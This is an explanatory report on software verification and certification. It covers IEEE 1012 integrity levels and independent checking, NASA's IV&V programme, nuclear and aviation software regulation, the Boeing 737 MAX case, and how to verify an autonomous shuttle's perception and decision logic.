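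Annex B of the 2004 edition gives an alternative scheme, which replaces mitigation with likelihood. Its matrix combines four grades of consequence with four of likelihood, which increases from left to right:

| Consequence of the error | Infrequent | Occasional | Probable | Reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 3 | 3 or 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Critical | 1 or 2 | 3 | 3 or 4 | 4 |
| Marginal | 1 | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 | 3 |
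| Negligible | 1 | 1 | 1 or 2 | 2 |

"Catastrophic" includes loss of life, complete mission failure and extensive financial or social loss. "Critical" includes major and permanent injury. "Marginal" is more serious than the word suggests, since it includes severe injury or illness. "Negligible" includes minor injury and inconvenience to operators.

The likelihood columns show the likelihood "of an operating state that contributes to the error", not the likelihood of the failure itself. For the detector, one such state might be low sun shining into the camera. If the campus loop runs west every afternoon, that state is common, even if the detector misses only one pedestrian in a million while the sun is low.

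A developer therefore cannot lower the level by promising that the detector rarely fails. This is sensible because the level determines how much evidence the project must gather, and a project usually has to choose the level before it has good evidence about failure rates. Some industries express the likelihood categories as probabilities, which IEEE allows, but these are still probabilities of the operating state.

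If the shuttle has no driver, the consequence of missing a pedestrian is catastrophic. If the contributing state is described as a person crossing in front of the shuttle, it occurs on every trip and the detector is integrity level 4. If the state is described as a person in a dark coat crossing at dusk in the rain, it may be only occasional, which permits level 4 or 3. Annex B defines the four consequence categories but not the four likelihood categories, and it gives no rule for how narrowly to describe a state. A project could therefore divide a common situation into many rare ones and call each infrequent.

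Adding the driver changes the grade little. A driver who looks away contributes to the accident but not to the detector's error, so on a strict reading the likelihood stays the same. The driver might reduce the consequence from death to permanent injury, but a critical consequence in a state of reasonable likelihood is still level 4. Mitigation affects the grade more directly in the cells with two numbers, where IEEE lets the project choose between them based on its recommendations for reducing risk. If the project classes the contributing state as occasional, it could cite the driver to justify choosing level 3.

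The scheme also requires frequencies that may be unknown. The hospital can count how many people cross the road, but the detector's mistakes may depend on something nobody has thought to count, such as the reflective strips on the porters' new uniform. In surroundings as open as a public road, engineers cannot estimate the frequency of a state they have not identified. This matters less for a potentially fatal error, because every cell in the catastrophic row is level 3 or 4, than for a critical error, where the level can be anything from 1 to 4.

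### Technical, managerial and financial independence

Checkers who share the developers' assumptions may do every required task and still miss what the developers missed. The 2004 edition addresses this in Annex C, which defines independent verification and validation (IV&V) by its technical, managerial and financial independence. The annex is advisory, and a project must decide how much independence it needs, "if any", so the edition does not require the shuttle company to hire outsiders even at level 4. IEEE notes, however, that other standards and regulations generally require full independence at that level.

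Technical independence means that the checkers took no part in development and work out for themselves what the problem is and how the system solves it. Someone who wasn't involved in the design is more likely to ask whether a person in a wheelchair counts as a pedestrian. The checkers should also use their own test and analysis tools. They may share a simulator with the developers if a second one would cost too much, but they must first test it for errors that could hide faults in the software. For example, if the simulator gives wet leaves the same grip as dry asphalt, both teams will calculate the same wrong stopping distance.

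Managerial independence means that an organisation separate from both the developers and the programme's managers is responsible for the checking. The checkers choose what to examine, how and when. They report their findings to the developers and the managers at the same time, without needing the developers' approval first.

Financial independence means that the developers do not control the checkers' budget. Without it, developers who were running late could move money from track tests to programming, and the checkers would have to stop testing early even if they had been free to choose their tests.

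### Five ways to organise the checkers

Annex C describes five common arrangements and rates each on the three kinds of independence:

| Form | Technical | Managerial | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | Rigorous | Rigorous | Rigorous |
| Modified | Rigorous | Conditional | Rigorous |
| Integrated | Conditional | Rigorous | Rigorous |
| Internal | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
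| Embedded | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |

In classical IV&V, the hospital might pay an engineering firm with no connection to the shuttle company. This arrangement keeps all three kinds of independence, but the hospital has to arrange a second contract and the firm has to learn the system from scratch. IEEE still expects the two organisations to work closely, so that the developers hear about problems quickly.

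Modified IV&V is common in large programmes where the customer hires one main contractor to manage everything, including the checking. This saves the customer time but reduces managerial independence, because the checkers report to a company that does at least part of the development. IEEE considers this appropriate for level 3.

In integrated IV&V, the checkers belong to a separate organisation with its own budget, but they work alongside the developers and review unfinished work. The developers get faster feedback, but the checkers may start to see the problem as the developers do.

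With internal IV&V, the shuttle company uses its own staff, preferably people who did not build the part they are checking. They already know the system, but they may share the assumptions that led their colleagues to miss an error, feel pressure not to test too aggressively, and lose their budget when the schedule slips.

Embedded checkers also come from the developer's staff, but their main job is to confirm that the developers follow their own procedures. Under Annex C, they are not expected to reassess the solution or run independent tests. A level 3 or 4 project that relied on them would have to expand their role, because checkers at those levels must plan their own system tests. Only the classical form is fully IV&V by IEEE's formal definition, which requires all three kinds of independence.

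*Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) adapts IEEE's three kinds of independence to software agents and gives some evidence that a fresh viewpoint helps. In its experiment, an AI model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, wrote three small online services and tests for them. These tests caught an average of 85.1 per cent of 46 deliberately planted faults. Tests written by a second copy of the model, which had not seen the first copy's conversation or tests, caught 95.4 per cent. The first copy had programmed some subtle interactions correctly but had not tested them.

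GPT-5.5, a model from a different company, caught 85.1 per cent as the checker, no more than the builder's own tests did. Sion and April compared only one pair of models, so the result may reflect GPT-5.5's ability rather than the value of model diversity. Independent checking also caused false alarms. Even after the researchers corrected a fault in their test equipment, the same-model checker would have blocked a correct program in 8 of 15 cases. The services were tiny compared with a shuttle, and no human teams took part, but the results support Annex C's emphasis on a fresh viewpoint.

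Separate teams can still make the same mistakes. Sion and April cite an earlier experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who found that independently written versions of a program tended to fail in related ways. If the hospital's outside firm also assumes that pedestrians walk, it can overlook the patient in the wheelchair despite having a separate budget.

### NASA's IV&V programme

NASA runs a permanent IV&V programme for its software-intensive missions. Its *Independent Verification and Validation Technical Framework* (2023) takes its definitions of verification and validation from IEEE 1012 and recommends that programme staff read the standard. The programme serves mission projects under formal agreements. Both the programme and most of the missions it checks belong to NASA, so the separation is between organisations within one agency.

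The programme examines some things more carefully than others, using a risk-based assessment to set priorities and a criticality analysis to identify the parts of a system that its checkers should cover. If a mission changes its software in a way that adds a hazard, the programme's managers reconsider those priorities and may add or drop tasks.

NASA has its checkers consider three questions in every analysis: whether the software will do what it should, whether it will avoid doing what it should not, and whether it will respond as expected under adverse conditions. For the shuttle, the first question would cover stopping for a pedestrian, the second braking so hard for a plastic bag that passengers fall, and the third a camera blinded by the sun. A test plan based only on the ten-foot rule could easily leave out the plastic bag case.

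After the concept stage, most tasks in IEEE's 2004 standard compare development documents with one another. The framework also addresses this weakness. Throughout the project, NASA's checkers should relate what they examine to the customer's needs and the system's goals. They should also consider requirements as a set, because each can be reasonable on its own while the set fails to achieve the goal.

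The checkers track every issue they raise until someone closes it, and their colleagues review the most severe issues before the mission project receives them. At major reviews, the checkers evaluate the project's documents, report whether the project has met the criteria for moving on and recommend what to do next. The mission's managers consider these reports but make the decisions themselves.

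### Using the risk matrix to regulate AI

IEEE-USA, which represents the institute's roughly 150,000 American members, has proposed using the integrity levels much more widely. In *Response to the AI Risk Management Framework* (2022), its comments on draft guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, it suggested stricter risk management for AI systems with a greater impact on people, with the highest tier for those that affect life, well-being and liberty. It recommended IEEE 1012 as a source of graded levels and of criteria for when to require independent checks.

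IEEE-USA's 22-page e-book *Practical Strategies for Regulation and Risk Management from the IEEE1012 Standard* (2023) followed in August. That November, *Effective Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a position adopted by IEEE-USA's board, cited the e-book in support of proper vetting for any AI system likely to cause harm. The board also wanted governments to look for models in existing legal frameworks before writing new rules for AI.

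Sumability's *New IEEE Standard Outlines Risk-Based Approach for AI Regulation*, a short summary of a magazine article about the proposal, gives the case for it. Lawmakers could adapt the matrix and attach legal requirements to each level. They could then regulate dangerous systems strictly without burdening harmless ones, require risk management throughout a system's life, and make independent review compulsory at the highest level. For example, a driverless shuttle might need an outside assessment and regular reports, while software that sorts holiday photographs might face no requirements.

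Engineers have decades of experience with integrity levels, and a law that grades AI systems this way is easier to justify than one that treats all AI alike. But the levels were designed for planning, and six of the matrix's sixteen cells allow two levels to give engineers useful room for judgement. Under a law, a company would always have a financial reason to argue for the lower level, and somebody would need the authority to overrule it. Lawmakers would also have to define likelihood as the matrix does. Sumability's summary refers only to "consequence and likelihood", and a law written that way could let a company lower its obligations by claiming that its product seldom fails.

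General-purpose AI systems, which can perform many different tasks, are harder to place in the matrix. A shuttle has a route and a top speed, but the same language model may write birthday poems for one customer and summarise medical records for another. IEEE-USA recognised part of the problem in 2022, when it told the institute that general-purpose systems deal with unpredictable inputs and need specially designed evaluations. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) identifies their unusually broad range of uses as one reason their risks are difficult to manage.

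Both axes of the matrix are hard to fill in for such a model. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (2025) distinguishes uncertainty about what the effects will be and whom they will reach from uncertainty about their likelihood. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) points out that there is no comparable historical data for emergent behaviours and sudden jumps in capability. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that some harms, such as discrimination, are hard to measure, and warns that numerical risk scores can compress uncertainty and create a false sense of precision. It adds that one risk may involve a family of interacting scenarios, which a single cell cannot represent.

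Despite these difficulties, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI accepts matrices as one way to express a risk estimate, as Ziosi and colleagues note. But the result from Annex B's matrix might not be very informative, because it would depend less on the matrix than on whether regulators consider the worst outcome a model could contribute to or its typical use. For a capable model, the worst outcome is catastrophic, which makes the model level 3 or 4 whatever the likelihood. Based on typical use, most models might be level 1.

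Regulators could avoid some of this by grading each use instead of the model. IEEE 1012 already requires projects to evaluate reused software in the context of its new application. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) discusses licensed bodies that would assess AI systems, and warns against applying their findings to a whole model family or developer. It proposes that lawmakers decide which systems need independent checks based on factors such as the severity and reversibility of harm, the degree of autonomy and the vulnerability of the people affected. A language model that answers passengers' questions about the shuttle timetable could then be level 1, while the same model would be level 4 if it dispatched the hospital's ambulances.

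Grading by use helps less when a developer is deciding whether to release a model, because nobody yet knows all its uses. The developer would have to combine many separate risks into one decision, and Ziosi and colleagues find it unclear whether a single unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable. IEEE 1012 combines grades by giving the system the highest level of any of its parts. This determines how much checking the system needs, but someone still has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

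## How evidence becomes a certificate

An integrity level determines how thoroughly engineers check the shuttle's pedestrian detector. Before anyone can run the shuttle, someone with authority must also compare the evidence with a rule and decide whether to allow it.

### From a rule to a decision

Safety rules are often broad so that they still fit designs nobody has invented yet. A rule for the shuttle might require only that it can stop safely for people in its path. A company and an authority could argue for years about what that means, so authorities usually publish at least one accepted means of compliance, which is a method they will recognise as satisfying the rule. Technical standards can provide such methods. Fisher and colleagues describe standards as guidance on proving compliance with regulations, and add that many existing standards are not used by any regulator.

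An accepted means is normally optional. The shuttle company may propose a different method, but it must then persuade the authority that its method is as good, which takes time and may fail. Many applicants probably follow the published method for that reason alone.

The company and the authority usually agree on a plan before the main tests, so that they don't argue afterwards about which tests count. The company then submits its evidence, and an assessor examines it, often by sampling. The assessor may work for the authority or for a private certification body. In aviation, the assessor may even be one of the company's own employees, acting on the authority's behalf.

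Approval usually comes with conditions. The shuttle's certificate might cover one software version, and only within the operational design domain, which makes the limits of that domain legally binding. After certification, the company has to report accidents and faults, and the authority can inspect the shuttle and suspend or withdraw the certificate. Without this surveillance, the certificate would reflect only the shuttle's condition when it was assessed.

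### Type approval, self-certification and third parties

Under type approval, an authority examines a design before sale, and its permission covers every unit built to that design. The European Union approves cars this way. The authority also has to check the factory, because the manufacturer could build later shuttles with cheaper brakes than the approved design specifies.

The United States uses self-certification for cars. The maker declares that its vehicles meet the federal safety standards, and the government can then buy vehicles, test them and order a recall. This gets new products to market sooner and requires fewer staff at the authority, but the public may use a defective product before any outsider has examined it. Self-certification works best when the rule contains a test that anyone can repeat. An authority can easily check whether a shuttle stops within 25 feet from 12 miles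 per hour on a dry road, but it would struggle to check a declaration that the shuttle responds sensibly to pedestrians.

A maker can also pay an independent company to certify a product. Intertek's *Functional Safety (FS) Certification* follows ISO/IEC 17065, the international standard for product certifiers, in four steps: application, evaluation, review and final decision. The standard bars the people who evaluated the product from making the final decision, so that someone with a fresh view considers the file. Intertek certifies complete systems, subsystems and single components, so a certificate for the shuttle's laser scanner doesn't cover the whole shuttle.

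Third-party certifiers depend on fees from the companies they assess, so authorities that rely on these certifiers have to supervise them. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF, 2024) sets out common requirements for recognising and monitoring the outside bodies that carry out regulatory reviews. The name for this recognition varies by country (designation, notification, registration or accreditation), which makes certifiers' credentials hard to compare across borders.

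Certification of a management system covers how a company works instead of a product. Under UL Solutions' *ULS Medical Regulatory Services Program Reqs Issue 17.0* (2025), for example, auditors assess medical device makers against ISO 13485, a quality management standard, by looking at how they control designs, suppliers and complaints. A well-run shuttle company could pass such an audit even if its documented stopping rule leaves patients at the kerb.

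### Where IEEE 1012 stops

IEEE 1012 covers how to produce evidence, but it does not appoint an assessor or give anyone the power to refuse certification. IEEE warns that the standard's minimum criteria do not guarantee a safe or successful system, and adds in the 2004 edition's disclaimer that conformance does not remove anyone's social, moral, financial or legal obligations. If the shuttle injures a patient, the company's V&V reports do not release it from those obligations.

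IEEE has a legal interest in including one, but the disclaimer is also accurate, because the standard largely leaves integrity levels, independence and fault repair to the project. A regulator that wants to rely on the standard therefore has to make some of these choices itself.

### Software in nuclear reactors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regulates the software in reactor safety systems, such as the software that shuts a reactor down when it overheats. Its regulations require a quality assurance programme that gives adequate assurance that important systems will perform their safety functions, but they don't explain in detail how to check software. The NRC's *References and Guidance* lists the documents that do: a review plan for NRC staff and regulatory guides for companies applying for licences.

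Regulatory Guide 1.168 of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopts IEEE 1012. *Verification, Validation, Reviews, and Audits for Digital Computer Software* (2013) announces the guide's second revision, which endorses IEEE 1012-2004, "with clarifications and exceptions", as a method acceptable to NRC staff for meeting the regulations on design verification and control. It does the same for IEEE 1028-2008, a companion standard on software reviews and audits.

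Endorsing a standard is weaker than incorporating it into regulations. Companies must comply with a standard that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) incorporates, according to the agency's guidance on digital safety systems. IEEE 603-1991, which sets minimum design criteria for reactor safety systems, has that status, although a company may use an alternative if it can demonstrate a commensurate level of safety and quality, according to Nuclear Plant Journal (2019). The NRC's *Incorporation by Reference of Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers Standard 603-2018* (2025) proposes moving to the 2018 edition, a change that requires formal rulemaking.

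The exceptions in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's original guide, *Verification, Validation, Reviews, and Audits for Digital Computer Software* (1997), show how a regulator adapts a voluntary standard. The guide endorsed the 1986 edition of IEEE 1012, which did not require independent checkers. The NRC added that requirement because its regulations require different people to design a system and to verify the design. The person accountable for V&V had to be independent enough of the person accountable for the design that the designers' schedule and budget would not compromise the checks. In the terms of IEEE's later Annex C, this requires some managerial and financial independence, although the wording allows the checkers to be a separate department in the same company.

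The NRC also added some of IEEE's optional tasks to the minimum, including audits and configuration management (the control of versions and changes). It did not accept a numerical reliability target as the only proof that a safety computer was reliable enough. Nor did it endorse IEEE's procedure for checking existing software as a way to accept commercial products. The 1986 edition let a project consider cost and schedule when deciding how much checking to repeat after a change, but the NRC allowed this only if there was still reasonable assurance of public safety.

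Later editions of IEEE 1012 changed many of the details behind these exceptions, so the 1997 list does not describe the current guide. The requirement for independence remains because it comes from the regulations. Since the guide's first revision, in February 2004, the expected level for safety system software has been integrity level 4 or an equivalent. A reactor company therefore cannot use IEEE's matrix to argue for a lower level on the grounds that a dangerous operating state is rare.

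Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) staff examine a company's design and development process, and judge whether the design meets the regulations and the process is good enough to produce safety software. They do not perform an independent design review, as NRC guidance from 2011 explains. Under one of the agency's technical guidelines, reviewers look for evidence about the process itself and evidence that it produced acceptable design outputs. Staff can also vary the depth of a review. For the small reactor designed by the American company NuScale, they set the depth by each part's safety classification and its contribution to risk.

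This approach saves effort but relies on a hard-to-measure link between good process and good software. Another Nuclear Regulatory Commission document on complex digital systems says that claims of complete certainty about safety "would not be credible". It recommends combining different kinds of evidence so that one can cover the gaps in another. A company that still cannot show that the remaining uncertainty is harmless should add a protective measure that does not depend on the complex software. The bumper scanner would do this on the shuttle.

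The 2013 revision of the guide was still the latest when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) updated its list of guides, *Power Reactors (Division 1)*, on 18 February 2026. A periodic review in December 2023 had concluded that the guide needed revising. The NRC therefore still endorses the 2004 edition of IEEE 1012, which IEEE has replaced three times. In that edition, IEEE warned that a standard more than five years old that has not been reaffirmed probably does not wholly reflect the state of the art.

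Slow revision helps reactor owners, who need to know which rules will apply to a plant that may run for decades. When the NRC issued the 2013 revision of its guide, it did not intend to impose that revision on existing licence holders unless the revision was already part of their licensing basis, and it continued to accept earlier versions from plants licensed under them. Two reactors can therefore comply with different versions of the same guide. The disadvantage is that a company that wants to use a newer technique, or a newer edition of IEEE 1012, has to justify it independently.

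### Airborne software under DO-178C

Like the NRC, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) endorses industry standards as voluntary guidance for meeting its rules (Nuclear Plant Journal, 2019). For conventional airborne software, the main such standard is DO-178C, which the American standards organisation RTCA published in 2011.

DO-178C grades software by the worst effect its failure could have on the aircraft. A separate safety assessment of the aircraft and its systems determines that effect.

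| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives to meet | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Every condition, shown to affect the result by itself |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Every decision, with each outcome |
| C | Major | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | No coverage of the code required |
| E | None | 0 | Nothing |

The last column concerns how much of the code the tests reach. Suppose the shuttle brakes if the camera detects a pedestrian or the scanner detects an obstacle. At level C, one test with a pedestrian in view is enough to run the braking statement. Level B also needs a test in which neither sensor detects anything and the shuttle doesn't brake. Both tests would pass even if the programmer had forgotten to connect the scanner. Level A requires a third test, in which only the scanner detects something, and this test would expose the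 mistake. A decision with ten independent conditions needs at least eleven tests at level A but may need only two at level B.

DO-178C's levels run in the opposite direction to IEEE's, with A as the strictest, but the principle is the same. DO-178C lists objectives and leaves the developer more freedom over how to meet them, whereas IEEE 1012 lists tasks. DO-178C is also tied more closely to the certification process. The developer first submits a plan for the software aspects of certification, the authority or its representatives can review the work at several points, and the developer finishes with a summary of what it did and which problems remain open.

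The FAA certifies the aircraft and approves the software as part of it. A program that has met all 71 objectives in one aircraft is not automatically approved for use in another. Nuclear Plant Journal describes a partial exception, in which the FAA can approve a generic computing platform for use in many aircraft.

DO-178C starts from the requirements that the aircraft's designers assign to the software. Software developers must refine these requirements accurately and report any problems they notice, but the designers decide whether the aircraft needs a function and whether the pilots can cope when it goes wrong. A program can therefore meet every DO-178C objective and still implement a dangerous requirement.

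### The Boeing 737 MAX

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. Both aircraft were Boeing 737 MAXs, and all 346 people on the two flights died. In each case, a sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was far too high relative to the oncoming air. A software function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) responded by repeatedly pushing the nose down.

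Boeing added MCAS because the MAX's engines were larger and further forward than those of earlier 737s, which changed how the aircraft handled with its nose high. MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, without a command from the pilot. It relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. If a pilot corrected the movement with the trim switches, MCAS stopped, but it could start again five seconds later.

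In a September 2019 report, the US National Transportation Safety Board examined Boeing's assumptions about pilots. Boeing had expected pilots to notice the unwanted stabiliser movement, pull back on the controls, correct the trim and, if necessary, switch off the stabiliser motor using a procedure they already knew. It therefore classed unintended activation in normal flight as "major". Its engineers tested the assumption in a simulator by moving the stabiliser, but did not simulate the faulty sensor that might cause the movement. In the accidents, that fault also shook the control column and triggered airspeed and altitude warnings, so the pilots had several apparent problems to diagnose at once.

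This was a failure of validation, because Boeing was wrong about how people would use the aircraft. A US House committee reported in 2020 that Boeing assumed pilots would react within four seconds, although one of its own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator in 2012 and considered the result catastrophic.

The classification mattered because it set the acceptable failure rate. Under FAA guidance, a major failure may occur up to about once in 100,000 flight hours, and a catastrophic one about once in a billion. A fleet of 400 aircraft that each fly eight hours a day accumulates nearly 1.2 million hours a year. That fleet would have about twelve failures a year at the major limit and one in roughly 850 years at the catastrophic limit. The guidance also does not allow a single fault to cause a catastrophe, so a catastrophic rating would have ruled out relying on one sensor.

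Indonesia's accident investigators concluded in their 2019 report on Flight 610 that Boeing's assumptions about pilots were wrong but consistent with the industry's guidelines. Given those assumptions, the use of a single sensor met all the certification requirements. Some of the fault therefore lay in the accepted means of compliance. Even a fully independent assessor might have passed Boeing's file if they had checked it only against the guidelines.

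MCAS did broadly what its specification called for, but verification failed on a related feature. Boeing's requirements called for every MAX to warn the pilots when the two sensors disagreed, but the display software gave the warning only on aircraft whose buyers had paid for an optional gauge. Boeing discovered the discrepancy in 2017, planned to correct it in a later update, and did not tell the FAA until after the first crash.

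The certification process also had weaknesses. Boeing originally designed MCAS for unusual high-speed manoeuvres. In 2016, after flight tests, Boeing extended the function to low speeds and raised the limit on how far it could move the stabiliser from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The US Department of Transportation's inspector general found in 2020 that Boeing had not submitted certification documents detailing the change. The FAA's flight test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers and the officials who set pilot training did not. Boeing was relying on pilots to manage an MCAS failure, but most of them had never heard of MCAS, which the FAA had agreed in 2016 to leave out of their manuals at Boeing's request.

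Boeing did much of the assessment itself. US law lets the FAA delegate certification work to qualified people outside the agency, and about 1,500 Boeing employees held such roles. An FAA office with a few dozen staff oversaw them. In October 2019 the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from NASA and the aviation authorities of ten countries and regions, reported that the FAA had known too little about MCAS, and been too little involved, to assess independently whether Boeing's proposed certification work was adequate.

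Surveillance after certification gave the FAA another chance to correct MCAS. A week after the Lion Air crash, it ordered airlines to add instructions for pilots. That December, it estimated in an internal analysis that, without a correction to MCAS, the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and the second crash came three months later. The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019 and cleared it to fly again in November 2020, after Boeing had changed MCAS to compare readings from both sensors and act only once for each event.

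### Whether makers should assess themselves

The practical argument for delegation is strong. Boeing's engineers know more about a new Boeing than outsiders can quickly learn, and flight-control specialists are scarce and expensive. Daniel Elwell, then the FAA's acting head, told the US Senate in March 2019 that doing all the work in-house would take roughly 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. An agency that tried this could spend most of its time on routine items such as seat fittings. Airline safety had also improved over decades of delegation, and a committee appointed by the transport secretary concluded in January 2020 that the FAA's certification system was effective and that delegation should continue.

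An engineer who delays a certificate may be delaying an employer's most important product. When Boeing surveyed its authorised representatives in 2016, 39 per cent of those who replied perceived undue pressure and 29 per cent feared the consequences of reporting it, according to the House committee. The FAA used to appoint such representatives individually and deal with them directly, but under the newer system Boeing selected and managed them. By the measures in Annex C of IEEE 1012, they had ample technical knowledge but little managerial or financial independence. It is hard to find reviewers with both expertise and independence, because the people who know a design best usually made it.

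The MAX case does not show that delegation alone caused the accidents. The mistaken guidelines on pilot response would have misled government engineers too, and Boeing's failure to share information would have harmed any certification system that depended on its documents. But delegation made both problems harder to catch, because fewer outsiders could ask why a function able to move the stabiliser so far relied on one sensor.

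It is probably better to divide the work between company and regulator by type of question. A company's own staff can reasonably confirm that a bracket bears its rated load, because the criterion is settled and another engineer can repeat the test. They are poorly placed to make the final judgement on a new function or an assumption about how people will behave, where the answer depends more on opinion and the commercial stakes are high. Congress moved in this direction in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The Act requires the FAA to approve the individuals who act for it inside large manufacturers, and bars it from delegating findings on critical design features until it has reviewed and validated the underlying assumptions about human behaviour. The FAA still depends largely on the manufacturer's disclosures to learn which features are critical.

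## Verifying a system that makes its own decisions

Boeing's engineers at least had a written specification for MCAS that they could check the software against. Nobody can write an equivalent specification for much of what the shuttle does, and the parts that engineers can specify need different kinds of evidence.

### Perceiving, deciding and acting

Engineers may be able to verify the shuttle's perception, decisions and braking separately, but Leahy and colleagues argue that moving from one to the next is difficult. The detector processes pixel values, the decision software processes symbols such as "pedestrian ahead", and the brakes apply force.

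The evidence has to form a chain. If a person comes within 66 feet, the detector reports a pedestrian. If the detector reports a pedestrian, the software orders braking. If the software orders braking, the shuttle stops within 47 feet, even on wet leaves. The chain supports the ten-foot rule only if the conclusion of each statement means exactly the same as the condition of the next.

Suppose the detector passed its test by finding 999 of every 1,000 pedestrians in the agreed test set. The test scored each image separately, but the decision software waits for three detections in a row to avoid braking for things like plastic bags. At ten images a second, this wait normally takes 0.2 seconds, which the designers included in their half-second allowance. If the detector misses the pedestrian in the third image, the count starts again and braking begins 0.3 seconds late. The shuttle travels another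 5.3 feet and, on wet leaves, stops about five feet from the pedestrian. This breaks the rule, even though the detector and the decision software both met their own requirements.

Misses also tend to occur in consecutive images, because a dark coat that the detector missed against a dark hedge in one image is still in front of that hedge in the next. A score based on separate images does not show how long a run of misses might last.

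The shuttle's actions also change what it perceives. Hard braking tips its nose and camera down. Pulling out around a parked van reveals one side of the road and hides the other. If engineers collected their test images while a human drove, the images show the road from positions the human chose, and the software may choose others.

### The missing definition of a pedestrian

A one-megapixel colour image consists of three million numbers, and a complete requirement for a pedestrian detector would have to specify which combinations of those numbers show a pedestrian. If engineers could write that rule, they could program it instead of training a detector.

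They can instead write the requirement in ordinary language, for example that the detector must report any person on or beside the road. "Person" then has to include a child in a pram and a porter half hidden behind a laundry cage, but not a statue, a face on a poster or a reflection in the hospital's glass doors. However long this list grows, a tester who meets a case not on it has to rely on a human understanding of the word. Leahy and colleagues describe the same difficulty with "reasonable" behaviour, which people recognise easily but struggle to express as requirements.

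In practice, labelled images mostly define what counts as a pedestrian. People draw boxes around the pedestrians in each image, and the detector's output has to match those boxes. This is a usable requirement for the images in the collection, but it leaves the correct answer for every other image to somebody's judgement. Validation has to establish whether the labellers had the right idea of a pedestrian.

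Engineers can still write partial requirements. They might require the detector's answer to stay the same when an image becomes slightly brighter, or its distance estimate to be within two feet of the true distance. These requirements are precise enough to test, and engineers can sometimes prove that a detector meets them. But a useless detector could also meet them easily. For example, one that never reported anybody would pass the brightness requirement.

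The usual measures of test coverage are inadequate for neural networks. A typical network runs the same multiplications, additions and comparisons for every image, so one photograph of an empty road can execute every statement in the code. Engineers could report full statement coverage without testing a pedestrian detector on any images of pedestrians. Stricter measures help only a little. In a common design, each neuron (a small unit of calculation) outputs a weighted sum if that sum is positive, in which case it is "on", and zero otherwise. A network with 300 such neurons has 2³⁰⁰ possible on-off patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Tests can switch every neuron both on and off while trying almost none of these patterns.

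Line-by-line traceability does not extend to a neural network's weights, the numbers set during training, because each weight contributes to many different answers. Leahy and colleagues want equivalents of code coverage, complexity measures and coding standards for the models that autonomous systems rely on.

### Testing and simulation

Testing runs the real system in a set of situations and compares each result with the expected one. It can exercise the actual camera, computer and brakes together, but it shows only what happened in the situations tested. Any conclusion about situations between those is an inference, and a riskier one for a neural network than for braking code.

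*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on an annual contest between solvers, which are programs that try to prove or disprove statements about neural networks. One set of problems uses three networks that recognise road signs, the best of which correctly identifies 96 per cent of German signs. Solvers had to determine whether each network would keep its answer if every pixel value in a photograph could change by a small amount, from 1 to 15 units. The winning solver found a change that altered the answer in 36 of 45 cases, and no solver proved for any of the 45 that the answer would stay the same.

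Solvers look for the worst possible change to a photograph, which ordinary camera noise is unlikely to produce, and the unusually compact design of these networks may make them more fragile than most. Even so, a correct answer on one photograph was weak evidence that the network would be right about photographs that differed only slightly.

Simulation runs the shuttle's software in a computer model of the road, the people and the weather. The software's choices determine what the simulated camera records next. Engineers can stage dangerous encounters without endangering anyone, and they can search for failures instead of sampling scenarios at random. After each run, a search program adjusts the pedestrian's speed and starting point to try to narrow the gap between the pedestrian and the shuttle, until it finds a collision or runs out of time.

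The results apply to the simulated shuttle. Leahy and colleagues point out that designers cannot model aspects of the environment they don't know about. If nobody has noticed that visitors step toward the shuttle to halt it, no simulated visitor will do so. Simulated images may also have cleaner edges or simpler shadows than real ones, and these differences might affect a detector even though a person would ignore them. Engineers can repeat a few hundred track tests in the simulator and compare the detector's misses in the two settings. Close agreement is a good reason to trust the simulator for the conditions tested, but not for snow if all the track tests took place in summer.

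### Model checking the decision logic

Model checking starts with a model of the software, which is a simplified description of its states and the possible moves between them, and a rule the software must obey. A program explores every state the model can reach and, if it finds a violation, prints the steps that lead there. If it finishes without finding one, the rule holds for every sequence of events in the model.

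Suppose the shuttle's decision logic has four modes: waiting at a stop, driving, braking and standing still. The camera and the bumper scanner each report the road as clear or blocked, and a counter records zero to three detections in a row. This gives 4 × 2 × 2 × 4 = 64 combinations. After three detections in a row, the shuttle must not enter or remain in driving mode.

The checker might print a sequence in which the doors close, a visitor steps in front of the waiting shuttle, and the detection counter reaches three. The timetable then triggers departure, and the software resets the counter to zero as it enters driving mode. The shuttle moves off toward the visitor it has already detected, and needs three new detections before it will brake. Road tests could easily miss this because the visitor has to step out in the short interval between the doors closing and the shuttle leaving.

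A system can satisfy a safety rule without doing its job. Fisher and colleagues give the example of an automated air traffic controller that prevents every conflict by grounding all the aircraft. A shuttle that never leaves its stop would satisfy the rule above, so engineers also need a rule that it must eventually depart if the road stays clear.

The main technical limit of model checking is the number of states. Adding twenty yes-or-no variables to the 64 combinations multiplies their number by about a million. Speeds and distances vary continuously, so engineers have to group them into ranges or use other techniques, and the simplified model may then differ from the real code. Model checking can prove that the software responds correctly to every possible report from the detector, but not that the reports are true.

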